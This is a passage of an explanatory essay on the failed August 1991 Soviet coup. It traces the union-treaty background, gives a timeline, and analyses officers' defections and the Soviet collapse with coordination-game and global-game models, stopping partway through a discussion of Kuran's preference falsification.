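# The August 1991 Soviet Coup and Failed Seizures of Power That Destroy the Order They Attack

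## The Soviet Union in 1991 and the three days of the coup

In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and tried to take power from the country's president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted to keep the Union together, but they gave up within three days. By the end of December the Soviet Union no longer existed, and its fifteen republics were independent states. Historians still disagree about how much of the collapse resulted from the coup's failure and how much would have happened anyway.

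A coup is an attempt by people inside the state to take control of it by illegal means, usually with armed force. The August plotters fit this definition closely because they already ran the army, the secret police and the government, and had no lawful way to overrule the president. A coup is a failed seizure of power if the attackers do not end up in control. The political order, meaning the institutions and rules by which people govern a state, may still collapse after such a failure even if the leader stays in office, as Gorbachev did for four months.

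### The centre, the republics and the Party

Four republics founded the Soviet Union by treaty in 1922, and by 1991 it had fifteen. Their populations ranged from 1.6 million in Estonia to 147 million in Russia, which had about half the Soviet total. Each republic had its own parliament, government and constitution, and the Soviet constitution of 1977 described each as a sovereign state.

In practice, Union-level institutions in Moscow made the important decisions. Together, the Soviet presidency, the Communist Party leadership, the KGB (the secret police and intelligence service), the army, and the Union ministries that managed most of heavy industry made up the centre.

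The Communist Party made this arrangement work. Until 1990 it was the only legal party, and its committees chose or approved the people who ran factories, newspapers, courts and ministries. A republic might be sovereign on paper, but its ministers owed their careers to Party officials who answered to Moscow. Unlike the other republics, Russia had no Party organisation of its own until 1990, because the central Party ran it directly.

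Gorbachev, who became the Party's general secretary in March 1985, loosened this system from above. Perestroika ("restructuring") was his programme of economic and political reform, and glasnost ("openness") relaxed censorship. He allowed contested elections, and in March 1990 the Soviet legislature removed the Party's constitutional monopoly on power and elected him to a new post, president of the Soviet Union. But by 1991 people queued for basic goods, prices were climbing fast, and the three Baltic republics (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) had declared that they were leaving. In January 1991 Soviet forces tried and failed to retake control of Lithuania.

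### The war of laws and the March referendum

On 12 June 1990 Russia's parliament adopted a declaration of sovereignty by 907 votes to 13. The deputies claimed the right to limit Soviet law in Russia, above all in finance and the economy, but did not propose to leave the Union. They then passed laws that contradicted Soviet ones. Other republics did much the same, and people called the resulting conflict the war of laws.

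The legal dispute over who owned state enterprises also affected government revenue. As The Christian Science Monitor explained in *Soviets Move Toward New Confederation*, these enterprises paid most of the country's taxes by handing over the bulk of their profits to the state. Whoever owned a factory therefore had a strong claim to its revenue, and two governments now claimed to own the same factories.

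Gorbachev answered with the only nationwide referendum in Soviet history. On 17 March 1991 citizens voted on whether to preserve the Union as a "renewed federation of equal sovereign republics" with guaranteed rights for people of every nationality. Turnout was 80%, and 113.5 million of the 145.8 million valid votes (77.85%) were in favour. The authorities in six republics (the three Baltic republics, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova) boycotted the vote, so the result reflects opinion in the nine that took part.

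Even in the nine republics, the referendum result is hard to interpret. More than 94% voted yes in each of the Central Asian republics, against 73% in Russia, 71% in Ukraine and barely half in the city of Moscow. The question also combined two aims that could conflict, preserving the Union and making the republics sovereign. On the same day, most Ukrainian voters approved a second question, under which Ukraine would join a union only on the basis of its own declaration of sovereignty. The result is decent evidence that most people in the nine republics did not want the Union to disappear that spring, but poor evidence that they wanted Moscow to keep the powers it had.

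Russian voters were also asked whether Russia should have a directly elected president, and they said yes. On 12 June 1991 they elected Boris Yeltsin, a former Party boss who had broken with the leadership and now chaired the Russian parliament. Moscow now had two presidents, Yeltsin for Russia and Gorbachev for the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev had never faced a popular vote for his office.

### The New Union Treaty

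Gorbachev had relied on the conservatives in his government during the winter, but he then changed course. On 23 April he met the leaders of the nine republics willing to take part at Novo-Ogaryovo, a government estate outside Moscow, and agreed to negotiate a replacement for the 1922 union treaty. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Nine Plus One Agreement*, describes this as choosing to bargain rather than use force.

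The agreement directly affected officials in the central government. Its main points, as listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Compromise*, included a new constitution within six months of signing, followed by new elections to the national institutions.

A draft from early July, summarised in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Treaty Would Divide Powers in the Soviet Union*, had three parts:

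- The Union would keep the organisation of defence, the conduct of foreign policy, the issue of money, a Union budget, and the gold and diamond reserves.
- The Union and the republics would jointly decide security, foreign, monetary and energy policy.
- The republics would hold every remaining power. They would own the land, the minerals and the water, levy their own taxes, and agree with the centre on what taxes it could raise.

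Under the treaty, there would still have been one country with one army and one currency. Much stayed vague, including who would own the defence industries, because the republics were to hand over whatever property the Union needed for its tasks. According to Siegelbaum, in the version published in mid-August, republic law would prevail over Union law and the public would elect the Union's president. The state would become the Union of Soviet Sovereign Republics, which dropped "Socialist" from the name but kept the same initials.

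In the early hours of 24 July, Gorbachev announced on television that the treaty text was complete (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Eight of the fifteen republics had agreed to sign. Accounts differ on how many would sign at the first ceremony on 20 August. The encyclopedia entry *Union Treaty* lists Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, with three more to follow in September, while others mention only Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Ukraine, the second most populous republic, had put off its decision until at least mid-September.

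### The Emergency Committee

The plotters called themselves the State Committee for the State of Emergency (GKChP in its Russian abbreviation), here the Emergency Committee. The Christian Science Monitor's *Official Report on Gorbachev Dismissal* (1991), a text from the state news agency TASS, gives its eight members and their posts:

- Gennady Yanayev, vice president, now styled acting president
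- Valentin Pavlov, prime minister
- Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB
- Dmitry Yazov, defence minister
- Boris Pugo, interior minister, in charge of the police
- Oleg Baklanov, first deputy chairman of the Defence Council and the arms industry's man in the leadership
- Vasily Starodubtsev, chairman of the Farmers' Union, a lobby that opposed breaking up the collective farms
- Alexander Tizyakov, president of an association of state enterprises

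Gorbachev had appointed several of the Committee's members. Yanayev was the figurehead, and Russian investigators later identified Kryuchkov as the main planner. Others, including Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, helped without joining the Committee.

The plotters' reasons for acting before 20 August, when the treaty was due to be signed, are fairly clear. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, calls the signing date "a key precipitator for the coup", and Siegelbaum also argues that the plotters timed the coup to stop the signing. In *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, a review of Robert Service's history of the coup, Sebestyen (2026) reports that Kryuchkov told his fellow conspirators that the treaty would produce a looser federation whose members could abandon socialism, and that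 Ukraine and others would follow the Baltic republics out. Once Yeltsin and other republic leaders had signed, the plotters would have had to cancel an agreement among elected governments, which would have been harder than preventing one.

The plotters also risked losing their jobs. On 29 July Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the Kazakh leader Nursultan Nazarbayev privately discussed replacing Pavlov, Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo, and the KGB had bugged the conversation. A speaker in the Russian parliament said that under the treaty the old party-state structures stood to lose "almost all of their power", according to a transcript at the National Security Archive. He opposed the plotters and had reason to make them look self-interested. But they had reason to take the same action in the same week whether they feared for the Union or for their posts, so their conduct does not show which fear weighed more.

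The plotters met at a KGB guesthouse in Moscow on 17 August and agreed to ask Gorbachev, who was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, to declare a state of emergency himself. If he refused, Yanayev would take over under Article 127 of the Soviet constitution, on the ground that the president was unable to do his job.

Some of the participants later denied that this was a coup. General Valentin Varennikov, the deputy defence minister, went to Foros and maintained afterwards that Gorbachev had told his visitors to do what they wanted. Gorbachev always said that he refused outright, and people who were at the house testified that the visitors left disappointed and nervous. Even if Varennikov's version were true, it would not make the takeover legal, because Gorbachev signed nothing and the Committee then falsely told the country that he was ill.

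### From 18 August to 26 December 1991

- **18 August:** The plotters cut Gorbachev's telephone lines at Foros; he refuses to declare an emergency or resign, and they confine him to the house.
- **19 August:** The Committee announces the emergency and sends about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow.
- **19 August:** Yeltsin denounces the coup from the top of a tank outside the White House, the Russian parliament building.
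- **20 August:** The day set for the treaty signing passes without a ceremony; the plotters decide to storm the White House.
- **21 August:** Three civilians die in Moscow overnight, the assault does not take place, and the Committee gives up.
- **21 August:** Ruslan Khasbulatov, opening an emergency session of the Russian parliament, calls the Committee a "self-proclaimed junta", according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of the First Extraordinary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1991).
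- **22 August:** Gorbachev is back in Moscow, and the arrests of the plotters begin.
- **23 August:** Yeltsin suspends the Communist Party's activity in Russia.
- **24 August:** Gorbachev resigns as the Party's general secretary.
- **24 August:** Ukraine's parliament declares independence.
- **24 August:** Yeltsin recognises the independence of the Baltic states, as the broadcaster RFE/RL (1991) reported.
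- **27 August:** Gorbachev threatens to resign unless the republics sign a Union treaty, again according to RFE/RL (1991).
- **29 August:** The Soviet parliament suspends the Party throughout the Union.
- **5 September:** The Congress of People's Deputies, the highest Soviet legislature, votes 1,682 to 43 for a set of transitional Union institutions, whose terms appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Law Approved on Soviet Powers* (1991).
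- **6 September:** The Soviet government recognises the independence of the Baltic states.
- **17 September:** The United Nations admits the three Baltic states, as Just Security (2022) records.
- **11 October:** Gorbachev seems to have the republic leaders' agreement to a new treaty, in meeting notes from the National Security Archive (2021).
- **6 November:** Yeltsin bans the Communist Party in Russia.
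- **1 December:** Ukrainian voters confirm independence, with 92% in favour.
- **8 December:** The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare that the Soviet Union is ceasing to exist and sign the *Agreement on the Creation of a Commonwealth of Independent States* (1991).
- **12 December:** Russia's parliament renounces the treaty of 1922 in the Supreme Council of the RSFSR's *Resolution on Denunciation of the Treaty on Establishing the USSR* (1991).
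- **21 December:** Eleven republics, meeting in Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, join the Commonwealth.
- **25 December:** Gorbachev resigns as president.
- **26 December:** The upper chamber of the Soviet parliament votes to end the Soviet Union.

### What the plotters attacked, and what they meant to save

The plotters attacked the treaty more than Gorbachev's leadership, since they offered him the chance to lead the emergency and removed him only when he refused. Their founding statement gave Union law unconditional priority throughout the country, the reverse of what the treaty's negotiators had agreed. Their first resolution, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) summarised it, also provided for dissolving government bodies that broke Soviet law, which during the war of laws could have meant almost any republic's parliament. They did not openly reject a new treaty. Their appeal, reprinted as Seventeen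 Moments in Soviet History's *The Putsch Addresses the Soviet People* (1991), promised a nationwide discussion of the draft but set no end date.

The coup's leaders meant to save the Union and the Party's rule. Their own statements show that they wanted to save the Union, since they cited the March referendum as a mandate and accused "extremist forces" of trampling on its result. It is harder to show from their words that they wanted to preserve the Party's rule, because in their appeal they spoke of the Motherland, public order, living standards and the people's right to choose their social system. Better evidence comes from the coded telegrams in which the Party's Secretariat told local committees to assist the coup, and from Sebestyen's account, in which Kryuchkov worried about the end of socialism as much as about borders.

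By 26 December 1991, Yeltsin had banned the Communist Party in Russia, and the Soviet Union, with no member republics left to govern, had ceased to exist. Gorbachev had lost his office, and the new union treaty that the plotters had tried to stop never came into force.

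## Why soldiers and officials did not follow the plotters

The members of the Emergency Committee already commanded the army, the KGB and the police, so they only needed their subordinates to keep obeying orders after Gorbachev disappeared from view. Most generals did obey for about a day and a half. Then the plotters ordered an attack on the Russian parliament building, and officers assigned to carry it out stalled, warned the other side or asked their superiors to call it off.

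### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in general why people stop obeying such orders, drawing on data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Some earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and others as an election among officers, who back the cause they prefer.

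Singh rejects both views. The historian Danny Orbach summarises Singh's reasons in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). The two sides in a coup come from the same country and want to govern it afterwards, so they seldom fight to the finish. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political views had little to do with the side they took. They tried to work out who would win, partly for their own sake and partly for their soldiers' sake.

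This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Singh, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, defines it as a situation in which everyone has "an incentive to do what others are doing". He models it on a textbook game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Officers may likewise disagree about who should govern, but most would rather belong to one army under the wrong government than to two armies at war.

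Plotters therefore win by making victory look certain. A coup "has to appear to be inevitable", Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*. He calls this "making a fact". Plotters seize the main broadcasting station and announce that the army is already with them, whether or not it is. Senior generals can do this more easily than captains, because other officers more readily believe that the army is behind a general. In Singh's data, coups led from the top succeed more often.

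The statistics are the weaker part of Singh's case. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that they depend on only two correlations, between coup success and the plotters' rank and between coup success and the outcomes of earlier coups. High rank might help simply because generals command more troops. The August coup helps test this explanation, because if rank brought success only through the number of tanks, the Emergency Committee should have won. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz calls the coup a least-likely case, since the top commanders supported it and it still failed.

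### A commander's choice

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a commander gets 4 if he ends up on the winning side and −6 if he ends up on the losing side, where he may face prison or worse. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed.

| The commander's choice | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the coup | 4 | −6 |
| Opposes the coup | −6 | 4 |
| Backs the coup and may have to fire on civilians | 2 | −8 |
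| Waits | 0 | 0 |

In this model, a soldier or official gains 4 if he sides with the winner and loses 6 if he sides with the loser, and the coup succeeds with probability p. The expected value of backing the coup is 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, and the expected value of opposing it is 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p. Backing it is therefore better when p exceeds 0.5, whatever he thinks of Gorbachev.

Now suppose that backing the coup also lowers the commander's payoff by 2, whatever the outcome, because he may have to fire on civilians. Backing is then worth 10p − 8, which beats opposing only when p exceeds 0.6. A commander who gives the plotters a 55% chance would therefore back them if he saw no risk of shooting, but oppose them if he did.

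He can also wait, which has a payoff of zero in the table whether the coup succeeds or fails. Without the risk of shooting, he backs the coup if p is above 0.6, opposes it if p is below 0.4, and otherwise waits. With that risk, he backs the coup only if p is above 0.8, and waits if p is between 0.4 and 0.8. So a fairly modest reluctance to shoot can keep much of an army in its barracks even when its officers think the coup will probably succeed.

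A commander cannot know the coup's chance of success in advance, because it depends on how many other commanders join, and they are making the same estimate. If they all expect success, they all join and the coup succeeds. If they all expect failure, it fails, even with the same tanks and the same political opinions.

Soviet officers had recent reason to weigh the consequences of using force against civilians. In April 1989 troops broke up a rally in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and killed twenty people. The public blamed the army. In *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, a paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, Brusstar and Jones (1995) write that the outcry probably helped those in the Defence Ministry who opposed using soldiers to police the country.

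Officers could also expect politicians to disown them. In *The Soviet coup of August 1991*, a thesis he wrote as a US Army major, William Vogt (1991) notes that Alexander Rutskoi accused Gorbachev of blaming the local army commander for the deaths in the Baltic republics in January 1991. Rutskoi was a decorated veteran of the war in Afghanistan, and Yeltsin then chose him as his vice president.

### 19 August: a show of force

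The plotters started with most of the advantages. At 8 a.m. on 18 August the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told the high command about the coming emergency and instructed the generals to secure key installations and keep order. Brusstar and Jones found no evidence that any of them refused. Early the next morning the Taman motorised rifle division and the Kantemir tank division drove into Moscow, along with airborne troops.

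The force had about 4,000 soldiers, 350 tanks, 300 armoured personnel carriers and 420 trucks. That is fewer than four soldiers per vehicle, so a large share must have been drivers and crews, and few can have been left to clear streets or hold buildings on foot. In a city of roughly nine million people, the column was mainly a display. It would frighten people only if they believed the tank crews were willing to fire, and the order to "keep order" did not specify what a battalion commander should do when civilians stood in front of him.

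The Committee had prepared for mass arrests by ordering 250,000 pairs of handcuffs from a factory in Pskov and 300,000 arrest forms, and the KGB had emptied Moscow's Lefortovo prison. But the plotters arrested almost nobody during the coup itself. The KGB detained four members of Russia's Congress of People's Deputies, and two writers later alleged that it had planned a much larger wave of arrests for two weeks after the coup.

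The most important person the plotters left free was Boris Yeltsin. They had considered detaining him when he flew back from Kazakhstan, but his plane landed at a different airport. Alpha Group, the KGB's special forces unit, then surrounded his country house outside Moscow but did not go in. Its commander, Viktor Karpukhin, later said that Kryuchkov had ordered him to arrest Yeltsin and that he had disobeyed.

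Others have questioned Karpukhin's account, and there is good reason for caution. Once the coup had failed, an officer in his position was much better off having refused an order than never having received one. The reason the KGB failed to seize Yeltsin remains uncertain, and the plotters may simply not have made up their minds.

Yeltsin reached the White House by 9 a.m. He and Russia's prime minister and parliamentary speaker issued a declaration, "To the Citizens of Russia", calling the takeover a reactionary and anti-constitutional coup. They asked soldiers to take no part, told local authorities to follow the Russian president's laws, and called for a general strike. Supporters spread the text by flyer, radio, fax and an early computer network. Workers at the newspaper *Izvestia* threatened to strike unless their editors printed it.

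Around midday, Major Evdokimov, chief of staff of a tank battalion in the Taman division, stood outside the White House and declared his loyalty to the Russian leadership. Yeltsin climbed onto one of the tanks and spoke to the crowd. The defection was tiny, and Evdokimov's tanks left the next evening. But Yeltsin's supporters handed soldiers flyers saying the tanks were guarding the parliament and urging other units to follow Evdokimov's example.

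According to Orbach, Singh argues that Yeltsin's people won with far less force than the Committee by persuading the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Brusstar and Jones agree that the White House defenders announced far more defections than took place, and that only a few troops changed sides. Contemporary reports of mass desertion are therefore poor evidence about the army, though they are good evidence of what Muscovites and officers were hearing.

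### The broadcasts

The Committee banned all but nine of Moscow's newspapers and shut down the Russian republic's radio and television, but other news sources remained. Ekho Moskvy, the only independent political station, came back on the air, and the BBC and Voice of America broadcast throughout. At Foros, Gorbachev followed events on a small transistor radio that his guards had overlooked.

At 5 p.m. on 19 August, five members of the Committee gave a press conference, which state television broadcast across the country. Yanayev, the acting president, said Gorbachev was tired and needed time to recover. His hands shook as he spoke, and some viewers thought he was drunk. Cameramen had hidden such things for earlier Soviet leaders, but this crew did not.

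Vogt counted 21 questioners in the transcript, of whom 13 were openly hostile, eight were foreign journalists, and at least two came from newspapers that the Committee had banned that morning. One journalist asked whether the Committee had sought General Pinochet's advice. The reporter from *Pravda*, the Party's own paper, asked about Yeltsin's resistance and read out his phrases about a reactionary coup and an indefinite strike, which the Committee had spent the day trying to suppress.

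That evening the main television news, *Vremya*, briefly covered Yeltsin's appeal and showed him standing on an army tank in the middle of Moscow, although the programme had strict orders to support the Committee. Viewers across the Soviet Union could now see that the acting president looked frightened and that Yeltsin, the man he most needed to silence, was still speaking out.

These broadcasts are the strongest evidence for Singh's theory in this case. A commander in Siberia had little other information about how the coup was going, and what he saw would have lowered his estimate of p. Vogt contrasts the Committee's conduct with Poland in 1981, when the authorities declared martial law and blacked out the news for three days. He wonders what the Committee hoped to gain by holding a press conference.

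### The assault that did not take place

On 20 August, after crowds had built barricades around the White House, the plotters decided to storm it. Two of their deputies, Vladislav Achalov of the Defence Ministry and Gennady Ageyev of the KGB, drew up the plan, codenamed Operation Grom ("Thunder"). Two KGB special units, Alpha Group and Vympel, were to attack with paratroopers, riot police, Interior Ministry troops, three tank companies and a squadron of helicopters.

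Nobody at the planning meeting objected. Boris Gromov, the deputy interior minister, later testified that no one there refused their task. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, said he had thought the operation a "dubious idea" but added, "I kept my opinion to myself."

Afterwards the same officers began to look for a way to avoid the attack. Karpukhin and Alexander Lebed, Grachev's deputy, walked among the crowd to see whether an attack was possible. Karpukhin and the commander of Vympel then tried to persuade Ageyev to cancel it, arguing that it would end in bloodshed. Lebed, with Grachev's consent, went back to the White House and told the defenders that the attack would start at 2 a.m.

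At about 1 a.m. on 21 August, a column of Taman infantry fighting vehicles ran into a trolleybus barricade in an underpass near the Russian parliament building. Three men, Dmitry Komar, Vladimir Usov and Ilya Krichevsky, died in the clash. The KGB's Alpha and Vympel units never attacked the building. During the night Achalov reported the size of the crowd to Yazov, who halted the troops on the advice of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. In the morning Yazov telephoned Kryuchkov to say he was "withdrawing from these games". The troops began to leave Moscow at 8 a.m.

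Accounts differ on what changed Yazov's mind. Sergey Parkhomenko, a journalist who was in the crowd, believes the three deaths horrified both sides so much that everything stopped. Brusstar and Jones give more weight to the crowd and the prospect of a massacre, perhaps even a civil war, if the troops went in. The explanations are compatible, since the deaths in the underpass showed on a small scale what an assault on the building would have involved.

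The generals' testimony is much less reliable than the sequence of events, and Grachev is the clearest example. By his own account, he joined KGB officials at planning sessions on 5 August and on 16 August, where they drew up a list of emergency measures. During the coup he attended the assault meeting while negotiating privately with Yeltsin's side, and he later became Russia's defence minister.

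Shaposhnikov, who also negotiated with the White House, claimed afterwards that he had been ready to attack the Kremlin from the air. But Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, said that Grachev and Shaposhnikov had supplied the paratroopers and transport aircraft for the build-up around Moscow, which began on 2 August. Gorbachev had dismissed Moiseyev two days after the coup, so Moiseyev had his own reasons to spread the blame. The U.S. Naval Institute (1993), which reports Moiseyev's claim, doubts that a love of democracy made either man change sides. The simplest interpretation is that Grachev and Shaposhnikov avoided committing to either side until they could see who was winning, as Singh would expect.

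Civilian officials behaved in much the same way. Yeltsin's government later found that nearly 70% of local Party committees had backed the coup or tried to stay neutral. Nine regions of Russia supported it, including Samara, Saratov and Krasnodar. Apart from Moscow and Leningrad, only three opposed it. Leningrad's military commander, Viktor Samsonov, announced the emergency on local television on 19 August. By the early hours of 21 August, facing hundreds of thousands of demonstrators and with the coup failing in Moscow, he had become neutral.

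Several central bodies distanced themselves from the coup only after the tanks had started to leave. At 1 p.m. on 21 August the Soviet cabinet announced that it had not been involved. At 2 p.m. the Party's Secretariat, which had told local committees to assist the coup, demanded to know what had happened to Gorbachev. At around 4 p.m. the leaders of the Soviet parliament declared his removal illegal.

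### Refusal, resistance or incompetence

Historians usually give one of three reasons for the failure: the army would not fight, the people resisted, or the plotters bungled it.

In *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, John Lepingwell (1992) compares two models of how the Soviet state controlled its officers, one based on their professionalism and the other on the Party's presence in the ranks. He finds that the professionalism model fits the evidence better. He argues that officers who saw politics as outside their job were slow to intervene and became paralysed once they had.

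The generals sent in the tanks on the morning of 19 August but would not use them on the night of 20 August. Their professionalism is a plausible but incomplete explanation, because they were just as professional on both occasions and it was the order that had changed. Brusstar and Jones distinguish between deploying troops and using them against people, and they conclude that commanders at every level were willing to do the first but balked at the second. Sebestyen, in his review of Service's history, likewise judges that the plot was certain to fail once the army refused to fire on protesters.

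"Refusal" gives most units slightly too much credit. Vogt thinks that most supported neither side, and he warns against counting every unit that ignored the Committee as one that backed Yeltsin. Waiting also carried little risk. When Alpha Group would not attack, its superiors threatened a court martial but did nothing. In the example above, they had left the payoff for waiting at 0, which was a bad mistake because they needed soldiers to commit themselves.

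Popular resistance is harder to assess as an explanation, because most people did not resist. Vogt argues that years of strikes, televised debates and street protests had worn away the public's fear of the state. He notes that in March 1991 at least 100,000 people marched through Moscow despite a ban and 50,000 troops. The eyewitness account in *Eternal Russia* (1994), however, stresses that few people answered Yeltsin's call for defiance and a general strike.

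Opinion polls from 19 August also suggest that the Committee lacked broad approval on the first morning and that much of the public had not yet taken a view. In a Mnenie poll of the Russian republic that morning, 23.6% of respondents thought that the Committee could improve living standards and 41.9% had no opinion. In Interfax polls, many Russians, including 71% of Leningrad residents, said that they feared a return of mass repression. Mnenie's question does not measure support for the coup, and Mnenie asked it before the press conference and before most people had heard of Yeltsin's appeal. The polls also do not show how many people would have resisted.

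The minority who protested were enough, however, because they stood around the White House. Singh concludes that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup and that civilians matter only when they can influence officers. Orbach thinks this understates their influence, and cites the failed Turkish coup of 2016, in which angry crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. In Moscow the crowd did influence officers. Most of the people around the White House were unarmed, so they could not have beaten Alpha Group, but they made it impossible to take the building without killing civilians. As a result, officers looked for reasons to avoid an order they would otherwise have obeyed.

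The remaining explanation is incompetence, for which there is ample evidence. The plotters left Yeltsin free with a working telephone, appeared visibly nervous on national television, and sent their prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, home drunk. Singh's theory complements this explanation by showing that these blunders mattered because each gave officers reason to think the coup might fail.

Rabinowitz argues, though, that plotters' ability to send a convincing message may depend on earlier conditions, such as how people regard the government the plotters want to replace or restore. By 1991 the Committee's members had little to offer that anyone wanted, as Vogt points out, and a better press conference would not have changed that.

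Arresting Yeltsin in the early hours of 19 August seems to have been the plotters' best chance. Alpha Group was already at his house, there was no crowd in the way, and the generals were still carrying out their orders. Vogt believes the coup would have failed even so, because the Committee would have had to repeat a massacre in dozens of cities. He may be right about the long run, but the first week is less clear. Most local Party committees were already supporting the coup or waiting to see who won, and a quick success in Moscow would have given those waiting a reason to support it.

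## What a failed coup tells people about the strength of a state

Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August 1991, three days after the Soviet state survived a coup attempt by its own defence minister, KGB chairman and interior minister. Gorbachev was still president and few people had died, so citizens might reasonably have concluded from the coup's failure that the state was stronger than it looked.

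The models game theorists use for bank runs, currency crises and revolutions predict the opposite outcome. In these models, a regime that survives an attack looks stronger afterwards, which discourages a second attack.

### Why survival should deter the next attack

The standard model is a global game, a coordination game in which each player has only a slightly inaccurate private signal of the regime's strength. A very large number of people each decide whether to attack. An attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, where c is the loss from taking part, and a person who stays at home gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least c.

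The regime falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ (theta), the regime's strength. If θ is 0.3, 30% of the population can bring the regime down. If θ is above 1, the regime survives even when everybody attacks.

If everyone knew θ exactly, any regime with a strength between 0 and 1 could either stand or fall, depending on what people expected of one another. The private signals remove this ambiguity. Suppose that people initially consider every strength equally likely (a "diffuse prior") and that their signals are as likely to be too high as too low. The weakest regime that survives then follows in four steps:

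1. People attack if their signal is below some cutoff. More people get low signals when the regime is weak, so regimes below a critical strength, θ*, fall.
2. A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so he puts the chance that the regime is weaker than θ* at exactly c.
3. Because errors are symmetric, that chance equals the share of people who would get a signal above the cutoff if the regime's strength were θ*. So at θ* a share c stays at home and a share 1 − c attacks.
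4. At θ* the attackers are just numerous enough to win, so θ* = 1 − c.

If c is 0.6, θ* is 0.4. Regimes weaker than 0.4 fall and stronger ones survive.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lets people attack more than once. If the regime survives the first round, everyone knows that its strength exceeds 0.4, and knows that everyone else knows this too. Suppose people now consider an attack large enough to topple regimes with a strength of up to 0.5. By the same four steps, the person at the cutoff would first put the chance of success at 0.5. But he must also rule out every strength below 0.4, where the attack would have succeeded, so his estimate drops below 0.5. He needs a chance of 0.6 to join, so he stays at home. If people considered a larger attack, his estimate would be lower still.

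The deterrent can wear off. If people started with a high opinion of the regime and keep receiving private information about it, a new attack may eventually become possible. Angeletos and colleagues expect crises to alternate between phases of tranquillity, when no attack can happen, and phases of distress, when one can happen but need not. Tranquillity follows the most aggressive attack people could have made, and it lasts longer when new information arrives slowly. The Soviet republics had no such quiet phase after August.

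### When the regime's own forces are the attackers

In the standard game the attackers are members of the public, and a failed attack shows only that too few of them took part. In August the attackers were the men who commanded the state's armed force, and they failed because their own units would not act, not because an army loyal to Gorbachev defeated them.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a republic's leader thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the centre can command force, meaning that soldiers would obey an order from Moscow to hold a republic against its will.

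He then watches loyal troops repel an attack by outsiders. The probability of this is 0.9 if the centre can command force and 0.4 if it cannot, since a few loyal guards may still be enough to stop a small group. His belief that the centre can command force rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.69.

Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that the centre can command force at 0.5. He then sees the heads of the army and the KGB attack, and their own units refuse to act. The probability of this is 0.1 if the centre can command force and 0.7 if it cannot, so his belief that it can falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 0.125.

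To connect this with the global game, suppose that defying Moscow succeeds whenever the centre cannot command force, and that defiance again reduces the payoff by 0.6. The value of defiance is then the chance of success minus 0.6.

| What the leader sees | Chance of seeing it if the centre can command force | Chance of seeing it if the centre cannot | His belief afterwards that it can | Value of defying Moscow |
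|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | – | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Loyal forces repel outsiders | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 | −0.29 |
| Army and KGB chiefs attack, and their units refuse | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 | +0.275 |

Both attacks fail, and the president stays in office both times. But the leader who had planned to wait becomes more cautious after one attack and defiant after the other.

The result is fairly robust to the starting belief. If a leader had put the centre's chance of commanding force at 0.8, that estimate would drop to 0.36 and the leader would narrowly choose defiance. From a starting estimate of 0.9, it would drop only to 0.56, and the leader would still wait.

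The result is more sensitive to the assumed 0.1 probability that troops would refuse orders even if the centre were in full command of its forces. Lepingwell's account of the army suggests that professional officers might refuse an illegal committee and still obey a lawful president. If that probability were 0.5, the leader's belief that the centre is in full command would fall only to 0.42, and defiance would no longer be quite worthwhile.

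This is a serious objection, but the same officers had obeyed the Committee until it wanted them to use force on a crowd. A lawful president trying to hold a republic by force would probably have had to ask the same of them. Their refusal is weaker evidence about the rest of the country, since soldiers who would not attack Muscovites might still have used force in Tbilisi, as soldiers did there in 1989.

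The refusals were also public. When Angeletos and colleagues add public news to their game, bad enough news about the regime can make a new attack possible in any round, although the news has to be worse if the regime has just survived an attack. This is the closest their model comes to August 1991, with the refusals as the bad news.

*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change people's beliefs about how widespread hostility to the government is. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may follow and another in which it certainly will not. The Emergency Committee unintentionally had a similar effect on beliefs, though onlookers learned more about whether soldiers would obey than about the mood of the public.

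### Hidden opinions and cascades

Changed beliefs about the army do not fully explain why so many people switched sides so quickly. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide how they feel while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after a minor event.

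Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they declare. What people declare depends on reputation, because each side rewards its supporters, and rewards them more as their number grows. It also depends on integrity, because pretending is uncomfortable. People don't consider the political outcome, since one person has almost no effect on it.

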